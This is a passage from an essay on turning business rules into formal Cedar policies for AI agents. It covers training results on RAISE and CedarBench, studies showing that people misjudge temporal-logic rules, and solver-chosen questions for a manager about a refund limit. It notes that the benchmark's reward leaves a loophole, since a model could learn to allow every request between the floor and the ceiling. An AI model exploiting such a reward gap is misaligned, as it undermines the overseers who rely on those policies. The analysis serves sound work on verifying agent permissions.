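Two further tests help to separate general skill from familiarity with particular scenarios. On CedarBench, whose plans the researchers had built separately, the two trained models solved 43% and 52% of the tasks, up from almost none. They had therefore learned something more general than one set of scenarios. The researchers did not test the frontier models on CedarBench. They also created 1,408 scenarios for a single invented organization. The smaller model, already trained on the main data, solved only 8% of the test cases, but 58% when it could read the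 plan. After training on 1,024 of the organization's scenarios, it solved 95% without the plan. Evidently, it had failed at first partly because it didn't know what the plan would require.

RAISE barely tests the refund sentence. Its scenarios exclude rules that depend on unrecorded history or on totals across many records, so the per-ticket and per-customer readings could appear only if a record already contained the total. Most of the scenarios concern a single action, and no organization wrote any of the requirements. The reward also doesn't depend on whether requests between the floors and the ceiling are allowed, so a model can learn to handle them in any way, including allowing them all.

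### What people can judge

A solver can prove that a generated policy and a reference allow exactly the same requests. But if the reference allows a refund that the company meant to forbid, the policy allows it too. Checking the reference against a second formal reference doesn't remove the problem, because the second could also be wrong. At some point a person has to judge whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning.

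Research on how people read formal rules supports only part of the claim that this person doesn't need to read the whole policy. Defenders of formal methods can argue that "No refund exceeds 200" is much shorter than the rules that enforce it, and that anyone can judge a concrete request, such as a refund of 150 to Dana on a new ticket.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right only 45% of the time. They tended to accept the rules, so they were more accurate when the rules were adequate than when they weren't. Participants who already knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. In a follow-up, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether active learning, with or without feedback,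 would help. They report an average accuracy of 65% and no significant difference between these conditions and a group that had neither active learning nor feedback.

This tendency to accept is a problem for a process like AutoCedar's, in which a reviewer approves one statement after another. A reviewer with this tendency would let through the most common fault in AutoCedar's plans, a floor that requires too much access.

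Those participants judged whole sets of rules. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested single short formulas, most of them about a panel with three coloured lights. They began the project after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining temporal logic in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They gave their questions to students on a logic course and to 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before:

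| Task | Students' answers that were wrong | Researchers' answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% and 24% in two rounds | 15% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% in both rounds | 28% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". For rule B, this would turn G (refund → O verified) into:

> refund → O verified

This formula applies only to the first step of a session. If the agent begins by reading Dana's file, that step satisfies the formula, and every later refund complies even without an identity check. Students also misread "until". Half of them in one round, and nine of eleven in another, thought "x until y" can be true even if y never happens.

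Some of the wrong answers were reasonable readings of the English. The researchers meant "Blue will turn on" to include the case in which the blue light is already on, but some participants wrote a formula that requires it to be off first. The refund problem thus arises even in a four-word sentence that specialists wrote for a test. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extends the catalogue of errors to the logic of finite runs, which fits an agent's session better.

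People did best with concrete cases. When Greenman and colleagues showed the researchers a formula and a particular sequence of lights and asked whether the sequence satisfied it, only four of 116 answers pointed to a misconception. The study also suggests that participants might have avoided one common translation error if they had been asked first for an example that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. A manager reviewing a refund has an even easier task, because she compares the request with her own intention and doesn't have to read a formula.

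The reply is therefore more convincing for concrete requests than for short properties. But none of these experiments used Cedar, and a limit on an amount is much easier to read than a temporal formula. The experiments also did not measure how often people notice a wrong Cedar condition or a request that a policy should not have allowed.

A company could still use a solver to choose which requests to ask the manager about. For the handbook's sentence, a model would propose several readings, and the solver would look for requests on which they disagree. The manager would then answer two questions: may Dana have another 150 on ticket 4471, and may she have 150 on a new ticket? If the manager answers no to the first and yes to the second, only the per-ticket reading remains. This procedure can distinguish only among the proposed readings. If the company meant 200 per customer per year and no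 proposed reading includes a yearly limit, the solver would not look for a request that tests for one, such as a refund next January.
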